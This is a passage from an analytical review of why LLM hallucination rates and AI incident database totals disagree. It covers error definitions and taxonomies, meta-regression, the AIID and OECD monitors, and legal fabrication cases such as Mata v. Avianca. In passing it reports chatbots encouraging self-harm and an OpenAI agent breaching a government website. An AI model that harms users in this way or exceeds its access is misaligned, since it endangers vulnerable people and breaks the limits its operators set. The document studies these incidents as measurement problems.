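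Exam questions have answer keys, so researchers have much less room to disagree about what counts as an error than they do with hallucinations. I² was still above 90 percent for exam questions, so a high I² in a review of hallucination rates would not by itself show that differing definitions were the cause.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of clinicians who work with these models. It reports factual error rates as a range, from about 26 to 36 percent, and recommends that future trials agree on a core set of outcomes that prioritizes safety and errors. This would help later reviewers if the trials agreed on how to count an error as well as what to call the outcome.

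Heydari and Alavi decided not to pool results, citing differences in study design, AI model, healthcare setting, outcome measures and definitions of hallucination. Only five of their 21 sources were empirical studies, and these did not report a common rate to average. One found that a model gave better answers in 88.5 percent of cases when it could consult documents, another reported a 43.8 percent improvement in factual accuracy, and a third found that 75 percent of models overlooked contraindications, which are reasons not to give a patient a treatment. A shared definition of hallucination would not have made these figures comparable.

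Error rates based on the same definition may still not be comparable if their denominators come from different populations. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a 2026 news report, describes an audit of 97.1 million references in published papers. The auditors counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication, and found 4,046, or about 4 per 100,000. They also cite earlier estimates that 30 to 69 percent of biomedical references written by language models are fabricated. The audited references include those that people wrote without AI, and authors and editors may have removed some fabricated ones before publication.

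### Medical taxonomies as a remedy

If researchers reported errors by type, a reviewer could pool invented references with invented references and leave out everything else. Several medical teams have proposed categories for this purpose. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, describe "hallucination" in medicine as an umbrella term whose meaning is still changing, and divide it into seven categories:

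- false or outdated medical facts
- incorrect, misrepresented or fabricated citations
- faulty medical reasoning
- neglect, distortion or fabrication of the context supplied
- harmful or unsafe recommendations
- failure to follow instructions
- other inaccuracies

*Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death analysis?* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses six categories adapted from earlier work: factual incorrectness, fabricated information, nonsensical or irrelevant output, self-contradiction, departure from the assigned role, and endless repetition.

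The two lists do not correspond exactly. The table applies both to the invented clinic summary from the start, changed to include one omission.

| Error | Six categories | Seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg instead of 10 mg | factual incorrectness | distorted context |
| A trial that does not exist | fabricated information | fabricated citation |
| A true remark about a dry cough that is not in the note | arguably fabricated information | no clear category |
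| Blood pressure left out | no clear category | neglected context |

A reviewer could match the invented trial across the two systems only if the six-category study reported fabricated citations separately from other fabrications. Under the seven-category system, the dose could also count as a harmful recommendation, because that category describes the consequence of an error and the others mostly describe its form. Two teams using the same list could therefore classify the same dose differently. Both lists also cover much more than false statements. A report that endlessly repeats one sentence is defective, but many researchers would not call it a hallucination.

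Fu and colleagues tested four models on 118 real forensic cases and recorded whether each type of error appeared in each report. GPT-4o made factual errors in 27 reports, fabricated information in 11, produced irrelevant output in 13 and contradicted itself in 8. Because one report can contain several types of error, these counts can't be added to get a hallucination rate. The number of reports with any error could be as low as 27 (23 percent), if every report with another type of error also had a factual error, or as high as 59 (50 percent), if no report had more than one type. Studies that use overlapping categories therefore need to report separately how many outputs contained any error.

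The percentages printed in that study are another reason for reviewers to extract counts. The results table gives GPT-4o's 27 factual errors as 31.9 percent, but 27 out of 118 is 22.9 percent. The percentages for the other three main models are too high by the same proportion, as if the researchers had divided by about 85 instead of 118. A smaller model that they ran on their own computer made factual errors in 9 of 30 cases, which the study correctly reports as 30 percent. A reviewer who copied the percentages would rank GPT-4o slightly below this smaller model, even though GPT-4o had the lower error rate.

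*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) adds another medical taxonomy and uses "hallucination" and "confabulation" interchangeably. More categories can make each study more informative, but they help a pooled analysis only if several teams use the same ones.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Differences in definition may explain the wide range of published rates. The best evidence comes from studies that apply several definitions to the same outputs. In the two reference studies, the choice of definition changes the rate twofold. In the orthodontic audit by Allaf and Ozcan, the rate for any hallucination is seven times the rate for clinically serious ones.

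Counting only severe errors can also change how far apart models appear. *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, reports hallucination rates from 61.9 to 82.3 percent when a program searches the responses for keywords. When a language model picks out only severe hallucinations, the rates run from 36.4 to 80.2 percent. The gap between the best and worst model grows from 20 to 44 percentage points, whereas the orthodontic audit found a smaller gap for serious errors. Part of the change may come from the method, since only the keyword search covered all 15,408 responses.

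Other studies keep the definition fixed and still find large differences:

| What changed | Rates under one definition |
|---|---|
| Information supplied to a cancer chatbot | 2%, 18% and 39% |
| Access to a clinical guideline | 4% and 42% |
| Reference knowledge for checking prescriptions | 4.7% and 19.7% |
| Topic of a literature review | 6%, 28% and 29% |

The cancer figures come from *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, which compared chatbots that used a cancer information service, Google results or no retrieved documents. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, the same models answered questions with and without a German guideline on oral surgery, and an automated judge graded the answers. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* ran the same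 213 prescriptions through both versions of its system, so differences between prescriptions cannot explain the improvement.

The last row concerns invented references. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o fabricated 4 of 68 references about major depression, 17 of 60 about binge eating and 14 of 48 about body dysmorphic disorder. The fabrication rate varied nearly fivefold across topics, even though the model and the counting rule were the same.

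The six reference studies from 2023 all nominally counted fabricated references, yet their rates ranged from 17 to 94 percent. The lowest rate would have risen to as much as 23 percent if the study had included book chapters and websites as well as journal articles. The counting rule therefore matters, but a much larger gap of about 70 points would remain. The studies also used different versions of ChatGPT and covered different subjects, and the geography study had so few references that chance could explain some of its extreme result.

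The date of a study matters too, because models improve. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, published in October 2026, reported no hallucinations in 36 English and 36 Chinese answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. This does not establish a rate of zero, because a model that hallucinated in 8 percent of its answers would still produce 36 answers without a hallucination about one time in twenty. But averaging this result with results for models from 2023 would give a rate that describes no model now in use.

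Differences in definitions clearly cause some of the spread in error rates, and in some comparisons a large part of it. The evidence does not show that they are the main cause. These examples are not a random sample of studies, so they cannot be used to estimate what percentage of the spread each cause explains.

### How to separate the causes

*Meta-regression* is the usual way to investigate why studies disagree. It extends the random-effects model by predicting each study's rate from its characteristics:

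y = b₀ + b₁(definition) + b₂(task) + b₃(model) + b₄(year) + u + e

The coefficient b₁ estimates how much the rate changes with the definition when the other listed characteristics stay the same. Reviewers then compare τ² before and after adding the definition. If τ² falls from 0.08 to 0.06, the definition accounts for a quarter of the between-study variance.

Meta-regression requires many studies, and the characteristics must vary independently of one another. A common rule of thumb is at least ten studies for each characteristic. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 meta-analysis with an I² of 73 percent, did not attempt a meta-regression because it had too few studies. The gastrointestinal and radiology studies differ in definition, task, models and year all at once, so a regression on those two results could not isolate which difference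 produced the gap. Adding more studies would not help if radiologists always used one definition and gastroenterologists another.

Raw data on individual responses would work better. If researchers published every response and reviewers labelled each one under several definitions, each response would appear in the data once per definition, with the same model, task and prompt. A regression could then estimate the effect of the definition by comparing labels for the same response, and the effects of model and prompt by comparing responses to the same question. It would also need a term for each question, because some questions are harder than others and responses to the same question are not independent.

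Researchers already use parts of this design. Von der Stück and colleagues included a term for each image when they estimated the effects of model, scan type and patient details. The cancer chatbot study used a regression to separate the effects of information source and model version. After adjustment, the odds of a hallucination were 16 times higher without retrieved documents than with those from the cancer information service, though this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 3.7 to 50). The model version made no significant difference. Neither analysis included the definition as a variable, so neither could measure its effect.

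For references, the extra work would be modest. The neurocritical care study scored each citation from zero (accurate) to three (completely fabricated). Its hallucination rate included every citation that scored above zero, while its fabrication rate included only those that scored three. If researchers published each reference's score and which details were wrong, a reviewer could apply one rule to all the studies before averaging their error rates.

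## What public incident databases count

Several organisations collect public reports of harm from AI systems and count them. These counts don't give a failure rate, as a benchmark does, because nobody knows how many times people use AI systems in ordinary life or how many times the systems fail. The totals of the two best-known databases differ about tenfold, and a single entry in either can represent harm to one person or to many thousands.

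### How a report becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020, relies on volunteers and editors. Contributors submit news articles, court filings and social media posts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors supplied 84 percent of submissions, and that most contributors submit articles they happen to come across.

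The AI Incident Database distinguishes incidents from reports about them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Editors look for a specific event and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's notice concerns an event already in the database, editors add it to the existing record. In one snapshot, 6,787 reports belonged to 1,405 incidents, so counting reports instead of incidents would give a total almost five times as large. Editors can also file a new event as a "variant" of a known incident if the system, cause and harm are similar.

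The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost entirely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the main steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".
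2. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models also label each article, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model compares the new event with the ten most similar existing entries and decides whether to merge them.

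The system gathers articles for four days after an event. The OECD warns that it is likely to treat later articles as separate events.

The AIAAIC Repository has the widest scope of the three. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it covers incidents and controversies related to AI, algorithms and automation. A dispute about a simple scoring formula could therefore qualify, even if few people would call the formula AI. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 poster, compared the databases' records and found that AIAAIC listed only a year for each entry, while AIID had fields for beginning and end dates. Having only a year makes it harder to tell whether entries in two databases describe the same event.

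### Near misses, hazards and controversies

The databases differ most over harm that did not happen. The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts a near harm as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A case where a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power therefore counts, but one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. AIID editors file risks that have not yet led to an event as "issues" and leave them out of the incident total. For example, researchers found that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition programs, but AIID did not treat this as an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness.

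The OECD classifies near misses as hazards instead of giving them a separate category. An incident requires actual harm, which can include damage to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights. A hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to such harm, whether somebody prevented the harm at the last moment or has only forecast it.

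The wrong dose in the clinic summary, 20 mg instead of 10 mg, shows how the two sets of definitions work:

| What happens | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The summary software catches its own mistake | usually not an incident | possibly a hazard |
| A pharmacist notices before the patient takes the drug | incident (near harm) | hazard |
| The patient takes the drug and is injured | incident | incident |
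| A study finds that the model often doubles doses | issue | hazard |

If the study caused a public row, AIAAIC might also list it as a controversy.

AIID and the OECD decide what to include by what happens after a false statement, not by its type. They treat a wrong dose the same way whether it is an intrinsic hallucination or a factuality error. AIID editors normally exclude hallucinations that stay inside a test or a private draft, but an invented legal citation becomes an incident when, for instance, a lawyer files it in court. An incident total is therefore not a count of hallucinations under any of the definitions discussed earlier, and a model could make many more false statements without increasing it.

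People who reuse the data sometimes blur these distinctions. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) takes its figures from AIID, whose editors normally reject general criticism of a product unless someone identifies a harm. The title therefore fits AIAAIC's scope better than it fits the data in the chart.

### Why the totals differ tenfold

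Mengesha and colleagues compared the two totals in spring 2026. Both have grown since:

| Date | AIID | OECD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026, incidents only | 1,460 | 9,218 | 6.3 |
| Spring 2026, with OECD hazards | 1,460 | 14,530 | 10.0 |
| Mid-November 2026, with OECD hazards | about 1,828 | about 18,935 | about 10.4 |

The later figure for the AI Incident Database (AIID) is the highest incident number on its home page, which may differ slightly from the number of incidents because editors sometimes merge records. The OECD total had reached about 19,565 by 2 December. AIID has also grown quickly, from just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared.

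*Definition* is the easiest cause to measure. Dropping the 5,312 hazards reduces the ratio from 10 to 6.3. This slightly overcorrects, because AIID would count some of those hazards as near harms. The OECD's language models also apply "incident" broadly. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a survey as an incident. In that survey, 19.1 percent of American workers replaced by AI said their employers had later asked them to return. The monitor also listed a prediction that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years as a hazard. AIID's guide would normally exclude both, because the first is an aggregate claim and the second is a forecast.

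Automated collection finds events that AIID's contributors miss. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 148 new AIID incident numbers from May to July 2026. The OECD's automated system adds that many incidents and hazards in about five days. It also covers news in many languages, while AIID depends more on English-language media, though recent AIID incidents include a surgeon's stolen identity in Slovenia and a bus that hit a stone wall in Japan.

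The four-day window can split one event into several entries. Suppose a chatbot user dies, the family sues three months later, and the company settles a year after that. AIID's editors would attach all the coverage to one incident. The OECD's system could create three entries, unless the merging step combines them. One OECD entry from November 2026 reports that Australia is creating an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June. The system labelled the entry an incident because of the five-month-old breach. Under AIID's rules, news of the regulator would have been another report on the June incident.

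*Composite stories* describe a pattern instead of an event, as when a police chief warns about a rise in AI-assisted fraud. AIID editors try to filter these out, but some get through. Many more reach the OECD's list, where a language model classifies articles, because the stories describe real harm and there is some reason to label them incidents.

Nobody has measured how much automated collection, the window and composite stories each contribute to the remaining sixfold difference. Automated collection adds events that AIID lacks, while the window and composite stories add entries but no new events.

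The gap is also wider for recent events than for the databases as a whole. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It reports 435 OECD incidents for January 2026 alone, more than AIID recorded in all of 2025. The OECD's six-month average, excluding hazards, was 326 incidents a month, about eleven times AIID's monthly average for 2025. Some of the difference may be temporary, because AIID's editors date incidents by when they happened and keep adding to past years. Stanford HAI cautions that its figures may not match the database's latest ones.

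### Twelve entries and 110,025 cases

Mengesha and colleagues tested both databases on one subject, chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm or fail to discourage it. They used a language model to find matching entries for 2024 and 2025 and then inspected the matches.

| | AIID 2024 | AIID 2025 | OECD 2024 | OECD 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 | 8 | 77 |
| Distinct individual cases | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

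The OECD had 85 matches over the two years and AIID had 14, about the same sixfold ratio as for incidents overall. But after removing duplicates and composite stories, the researchers found only four individual cases in the OECD's entries and eight in AIID's. The comparison is rough because they searched the two databases differently and the AIID cases include suicidal thoughts as well as acts. Suicides that lead to lawsuits also stay in the news for months, so the OECD's system probably splits them into multiple entries more often than it would a minor bus crash.

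AIID has a different problem, because one entry can describe a single instance of harm or thousands. The language model estimated how many instances each matching entry described. Its estimates totaled two for the two entries from 2024, and between 10,014 and 110,025 for the twelve from 2025. Six of the twelve were individual cases, and three were safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies. The other three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement from OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a study of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The OpenAI statement and the study of chatbot characters account for nearly all of the increase.

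The same records therefore show a sixfold rise in entries, a threefold rise in individual cases, and a rise of at least 5,000-fold in instances of harm. The last figure is the least credible because the model seems to have counted people at risk as people harmed. OpenAI's statement concerned users who showed signs of distress, whether or not a chatbot had replied badly to them.

The same thing happened when the researchers searched AIID for investment scams that used deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio). Matching entries rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, but the upper estimate of people who lost money rose from 1,101 to 970,166. In 2025, by comparison, the FBI received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI.

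Even with a clear rule about what counts as an incident, events that cause very different amounts of harm can count equally. AIID's Incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 involved a bus in Japan and injured nobody. Both are specific events that fit the definition, so each adds one to the total.

### A structured question

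Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts begin with a precise question instead of a database total. Their format, called SORT, has four parts, which the self-harm study filled in as follows:

| Part | Meaning | In the self-harm study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | who or what is at risk | conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | what exposes them to the harm | the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
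| Risk event | the harm to count | the chatbot encourages them, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | the period | one calendar year |

The risk event determines the case definition and the unit of count, and the subject and opportunity together determine the denominator. Analysts using SORT can ask different questions. One could count conversations and another could count teenagers who died, as long as each states the choice.

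The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using direct measurements first, then estimates that combine several partial sources, then expert judgment. If the experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases normally provide only a minimum, since the true number of harms should be at least the number recorded. That holds only if the entries describe actual harms, which the OpenAI example puts in doubt.

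No source had complete figures for harmful conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues combined several. They estimated the number of Americans who used chatbots each week and applied an OpenAI figure from October 2025, that about 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then multiplied by the share of such conversations in which the model responded badly:

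exposure = weekly users × 0.0015 × number of weeks

harm = exposure × share of bad responses

In January 2024, for example, about 34 million weekly users would have had 51,000 such conversations a week. With bad responses in 60 percent of them, about 31,000 would count as harm. The yearly totals were:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
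| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm rose, but each conversation became less likely to go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating". They use "escalating" for cases where exposure and harm per exposure both rise. Their simulation, which allowed for errors in the estimates, gave mitigating a weight of 58.6 percent and escalating 9.8 percent, with the remaining 31.6 percent unclassifiable.

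The estimated levels are much less reliable than the direction of change. OpenAI measured bad responses on conversations it had chosen because they were challenging, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones. The method also assumes that the 0.15 percent figure held throughout both years and for every company's chatbot. Because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, the fall in harm per exposure comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own evaluation. If what OpenAI calls an "undesired" response differs from the risk event in the question, the data have the same problem of inconsistent definitions.

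Yearly totals can also hide a decline within the year. The estimated share of bad responses was 60 percent until July 2025 and 8 percent from October. ChatGPT's user numbers grew by roughly 40 percent between July and December, if growth was steady over the year. On these assumptions, the monthly number of harmful conversations fell by about 80 percent in the second half of 2025, although the yearly total was higher than in 2024.

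People can also disagree about individual entries when the question is precise. When four people judged whether a sample of AIID entries matched a question about chatbots, their average kappa was 0.68. For three people who judged entries about injuries from self-driving cars, it was 0.56. The language model agreed with the human raters slightly more than they agreed with one another, but there were too few raters to conclude much.

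### Media attention, language and growing use

Annual totals often serve as evidence that AI is becoming more harmful. Booth (2026), in *TIME*, magazine, reports that AIID incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and Stanford HAI's figures imply a further 55 percent in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such totals mix three quantities, which one can write as

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

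If AI use tripled, harmful incidents per use halved and databases recorded the same share of them, the recorded total would rise by 50 percent even though AI had become safer to use.

Definitions affect only part of the last of the three terms. Before a harm enters a database, it must be detectable, somebody must recognise AI as a cause, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who will report it, and the database must pick up the report. Finally, the harm must meet the database's definition. If half the harms reaching each of these six stages passed it, one in 64 would appear in the database. A definition broad enough to admit every harm that reached the last stage would raise that only to one in 32.

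Those missing harms tend to be ones that received little public attention. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a shocking chatbot reply in the United States, which can spread on social media and draw a public statement from the company, with a credit-scoring system that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. In the second case, no one can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the system. Even if two databases agreed on every definition, both would probably contain the first case and lack the second. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to treat an absence of records as evidence that a country or industry has no incidents.

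Media attention also changes over time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage grows for some, declines for others and fluctuates for the rest. According to the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while an OECD presentation about the same system described the share as stable. Either result suggests that part of the rise in the totals comes from a greater volume of AI news. But the share does not measure the rate of harm, since more articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it even if harm stayed the same.

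A total can rise under an unchanged definition if people or programs start applying that definition differently. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries since. Part of the jump from 8 to 77 self-harm matches could therefore come from the new method. AIID's editors adopted an expanded guide in October 2026, which could similarly affect later comparisons.

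Better records for self-driving cars make it possible to estimate crash reports per mile. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles while the number of reports nearly doubled. These figures still count reports, so a crash that two companies report can appear twice.

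## How recorded incidents are classified

A count of incidents does not show what went wrong or who was harmed, so several teams have added codes to records in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Each team uses a *failure taxonomy*, a set of named categories with rules for assigning failures to them. The taxonomies cover different parts of the database, and people who apply them to the same event may record quite different things.

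The lawsuit Mata v. Avianca is a good test case. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and in 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such lawsuits, the lawyers at first stood by the decisions and submitted supposed copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

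### The taxonomies on AIID records

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed its taxonomy to record harm. In the original version, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes, annotators recorded the type of harm, its severity on a scale from negligible to critical, and whether it happened or was a near miss. They also recorded whether it was an accident and how independently the system worked. A field for causes had three main options:

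- *specification*, when the system did not do what its designers or operators really wanted
- *robustness*, when it failed because of its surroundings or inputs
- *assurance*, when people could not adequately monitor or control it

In CSET's next version, CSETv1, annotators first check for "AI harm". An entity must have experienced harm, and annotators must be able to link that harm directly to the behavior of an AI system. They then separate tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues review their codes.

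Many incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) do not meet CSET's definition of AI harm, and the share that does varies widely by sector. In the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of the 16 coded incidents in law enforcement meet the definition, but only 6 of the 15 in education do. The two sectors therefore look about equal when all coded incidents are counted, but law enforcement has more than twice as many when only AI harms are counted.

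The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy classifies the technical causes of incidents. Annotators record what the system was for (such as face recognition), what technology it used, and which technical failure contributed to the harm. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, point out that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident. GMF annotators therefore mark each label as "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable, and attach the passages from news reports that support it. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "generalization failure" as a known cause of 68 incidents and a potential cause of 24, so including potential causes raises the count by about a third over known causes alone.

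The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks described in earlier publications, supplies two more taxonomies. The causal taxonomy has three fields: whether an AI system or a human was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the system was deployed. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 23 subdomains. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, Simon Mylius's project generated the labels for both taxonomies automatically.

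| Taxonomy | Main subject | Who or what assigns the codes | Incidents coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET version 0 | harm, with a field for broad causes | two annotators, then reviewers | about 100 |
| CSET version 1 | whether and how an AI system harmed someone | two annotators, then reviewers | 214 in 2024 |
| GMF | technical causes | annotators who quote their evidence | 188 in 2024 |
| MIT causal and domain | type of risk and its origin | a program | 988 |

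The 2024 figures come from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The database then had just over 750 incidents, so CSET's second version covered about 28 percent of them and GMF about 25 percent. MIT's 988 incidents would be about 54 percent of the database in November 2026. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody had applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database.

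### Mata v. Avianca in each taxonomy

The AI Incident Database's record of the Mata case, *Incident 541*, shows only MIT codes. The CSET and GMF rows in the table below illustrate how the published definitions could apply to the facts of the case, and are not codes that CSET or GMF annotators assigned.

| Taxonomy | Codes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MIT domain | misinformation; false or misleading information | published |
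| MIT causal | AI; unintentional; after deployment | published |
| CSET version 0 | financial harm; negligible or moderate; accident; low autonomy; specification | illustration |
| CSET version 1 | tangible financial harm; professional services; a human acts on the system's suggestions | illustration |
| GMF | chatbot; transformer (a type of neural network); misinformation generation hazard | illustration |

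Several of these choices are debatable. In CSET's original version, negligible harm means a minor expense that is "easily remedied", and moderate harm includes a material effect on someone's finances. A $5,000 fine could fit either definition, depending on how much money the lawyers had. Whether "accident" is the right code depends on whose expectations count. CSET's definition of "deliberate or expected" covers a system that behaved more or less as at least one responsible party expected, so an annotator who believed OpenAI knew that ChatGPT invented sources could choose that code instead.

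CSET's later version requires a direct link between the AI system and the harm. The judge fined the lawyers partly because they failed to check the brief and then defended it. An annotator could conclude that the lawyers' conduct caused the fine, in which case Mata would be an AIID incident but not a case of AI harm.

MIT's published codes for Mata leave out the lawyers' role. MIT counts improper use of AI as a human cause, and one of its subdomains is "overreliance and unsafe use". Both labels fit Mata about as well as the codes it received, but the record has only one value in each field. Anyone using the MIT labels to count cases of overreliance would miss one of the best-known examples.

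### A database for court filings

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025 because he found little data on hallucinations in law. He records what was wrong with each filing rather than the harm or technical cause. His main categories are fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated advice, and he notes whether the problem concerns case law, legislation or evidence.

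For Mata, Charlotin lists ten fabricated items, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. The ten may include citations inside the fake copies as well as the invented decisions in the original brief. The lawsuit can therefore count as one incident, at least six invented decisions, or 18 faulty items. It also has 58 reports in AIID, the most for any incident when *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the database.

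Charlotin includes a case if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He normally excludes mere allegations but makes some exceptions, which he describes as a judgment call. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed cases, so its British total of 100 is not directly comparable with the British entries in Charlotin's database.

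"Hallucination" also has a broad meaning in Charlotin's database. One entry concerns a Brazilian lawyer who filed a "fable" written with ChatGPT, although a fable does not usually claim to be fact. Another is a Colorado case in which the faults included a repealed law. Bang and colleagues exclude answers that are merely out of date from their definition, so they would not call that a hallucination if the law was repealed after the model's training data ended.

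The database grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). But new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases overall.

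Part of this decline may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates and the second-quarter cases were evenly spread, only about 700 cases were decided after 17 May. The database grew by 879 in that time, so Charlotin presumably added about 180 older cases. He will probably find more cases from the recent quarters too.

Researchers can use a specialised database to answer questions that a general one does not cover. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society used Charlotin's data to study 114 American cases in which lawyers had filed suspected or proven AI errors, and found that 90 percent of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. None of the taxonomies above has a main field for the size of the organisation that used the AI system.

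### Repeated filings in the AI Incident Database

Lawyers have made the same mistake many times since Mata. AIID's editors could keep such repetition out of the total by filing later cases as "variants" of the first, but they have given many of the later lawsuits their own incident numbers:

| Incident | Lawsuit | How the title describes the error |
|---|---|---|
| 541 | Mata v. Avianca | "False Court Case Law" |
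| 1145 | Coomer v. Lindell | "AI-Generated Legal Citations" |
| 1533 | Withers v. City of Aberdeen | "Hallucinated Citations" |
| 1571 | LNU v. Blanche | "Probable Hallucinations" |
| 1658 | Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor | "Fabricated Legal Authorities" |

Giving each lawsuit its own incident number is defensible because the victims differ and often nobody can tell whether the AI system was the same. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1571* (2026), for example, names only "large language models" and two general types of legal software. But the database then counts roughly by lawsuit, not by filing. In Withers, lawyers on both sides submitted false citations and a judge fined four of them, all of which is covered in one record, *Incident 1533*.

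The OECD's automated monitor can combine even more cases into one incident. Its incident *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025) covers lawyers in California, New Jersey and elsewhere. Another, *Generative AI Hallucinations Undermine Legal Proceedings* (2024), is based on a general article that discusses the problem and also warns about political deepfakes.

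Charlotin's 2,334 court cases outnumber all the incidents in AIID, which had about 1,828 in mid-November. AIID must be missing many of these cases, so their share of its records doesn't show how common they are compared with, say, self-driving car crashes. *Lessons for Editors* calls this problem "multiplicity". When millions of people use a language model, even a small probability of hallucination can affect thousands of them, and no editor could write a record for each.

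The databases also date the same case differently. AIID dates LNU v. Blanche to October 2025, when the appeals court questioned the lawyers about their citations, because its editors could not establish when the lawyers had filed the briefs. Charlotin sorts cases by decision date, which would put this one in 2026, since the court imposed sanctions that June. An annual comparison of the two databases would therefore place the same case in different years.

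### What a search for "hallucination" misses

Only two of the five titles above contain a form of the word "hallucination". A search of titles for that exact word finds LNU v. Blanche but misses Withers, which uses "hallucinated". Searching the descriptions too would help, since the Mata description includes the statement that ChatGPT "hallucinated court cases".

Editors and journalists use many other words for the same kind of failure. The AI Incident Database's *AI-assisted legal research systems* page uses the phrase "fabricated legal authorities" for the Meni-Siliga filings. Another record in the database includes a news report about "phantom" quotations in a case over government layoffs. A report there on a copyright case against Anthropic mentions an "incorrect footnote" in an expert's statement, a phrase that could equally describe an ordinary human mistake. These are examples of the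 jangle fallacy, in which different names hide a common problem.

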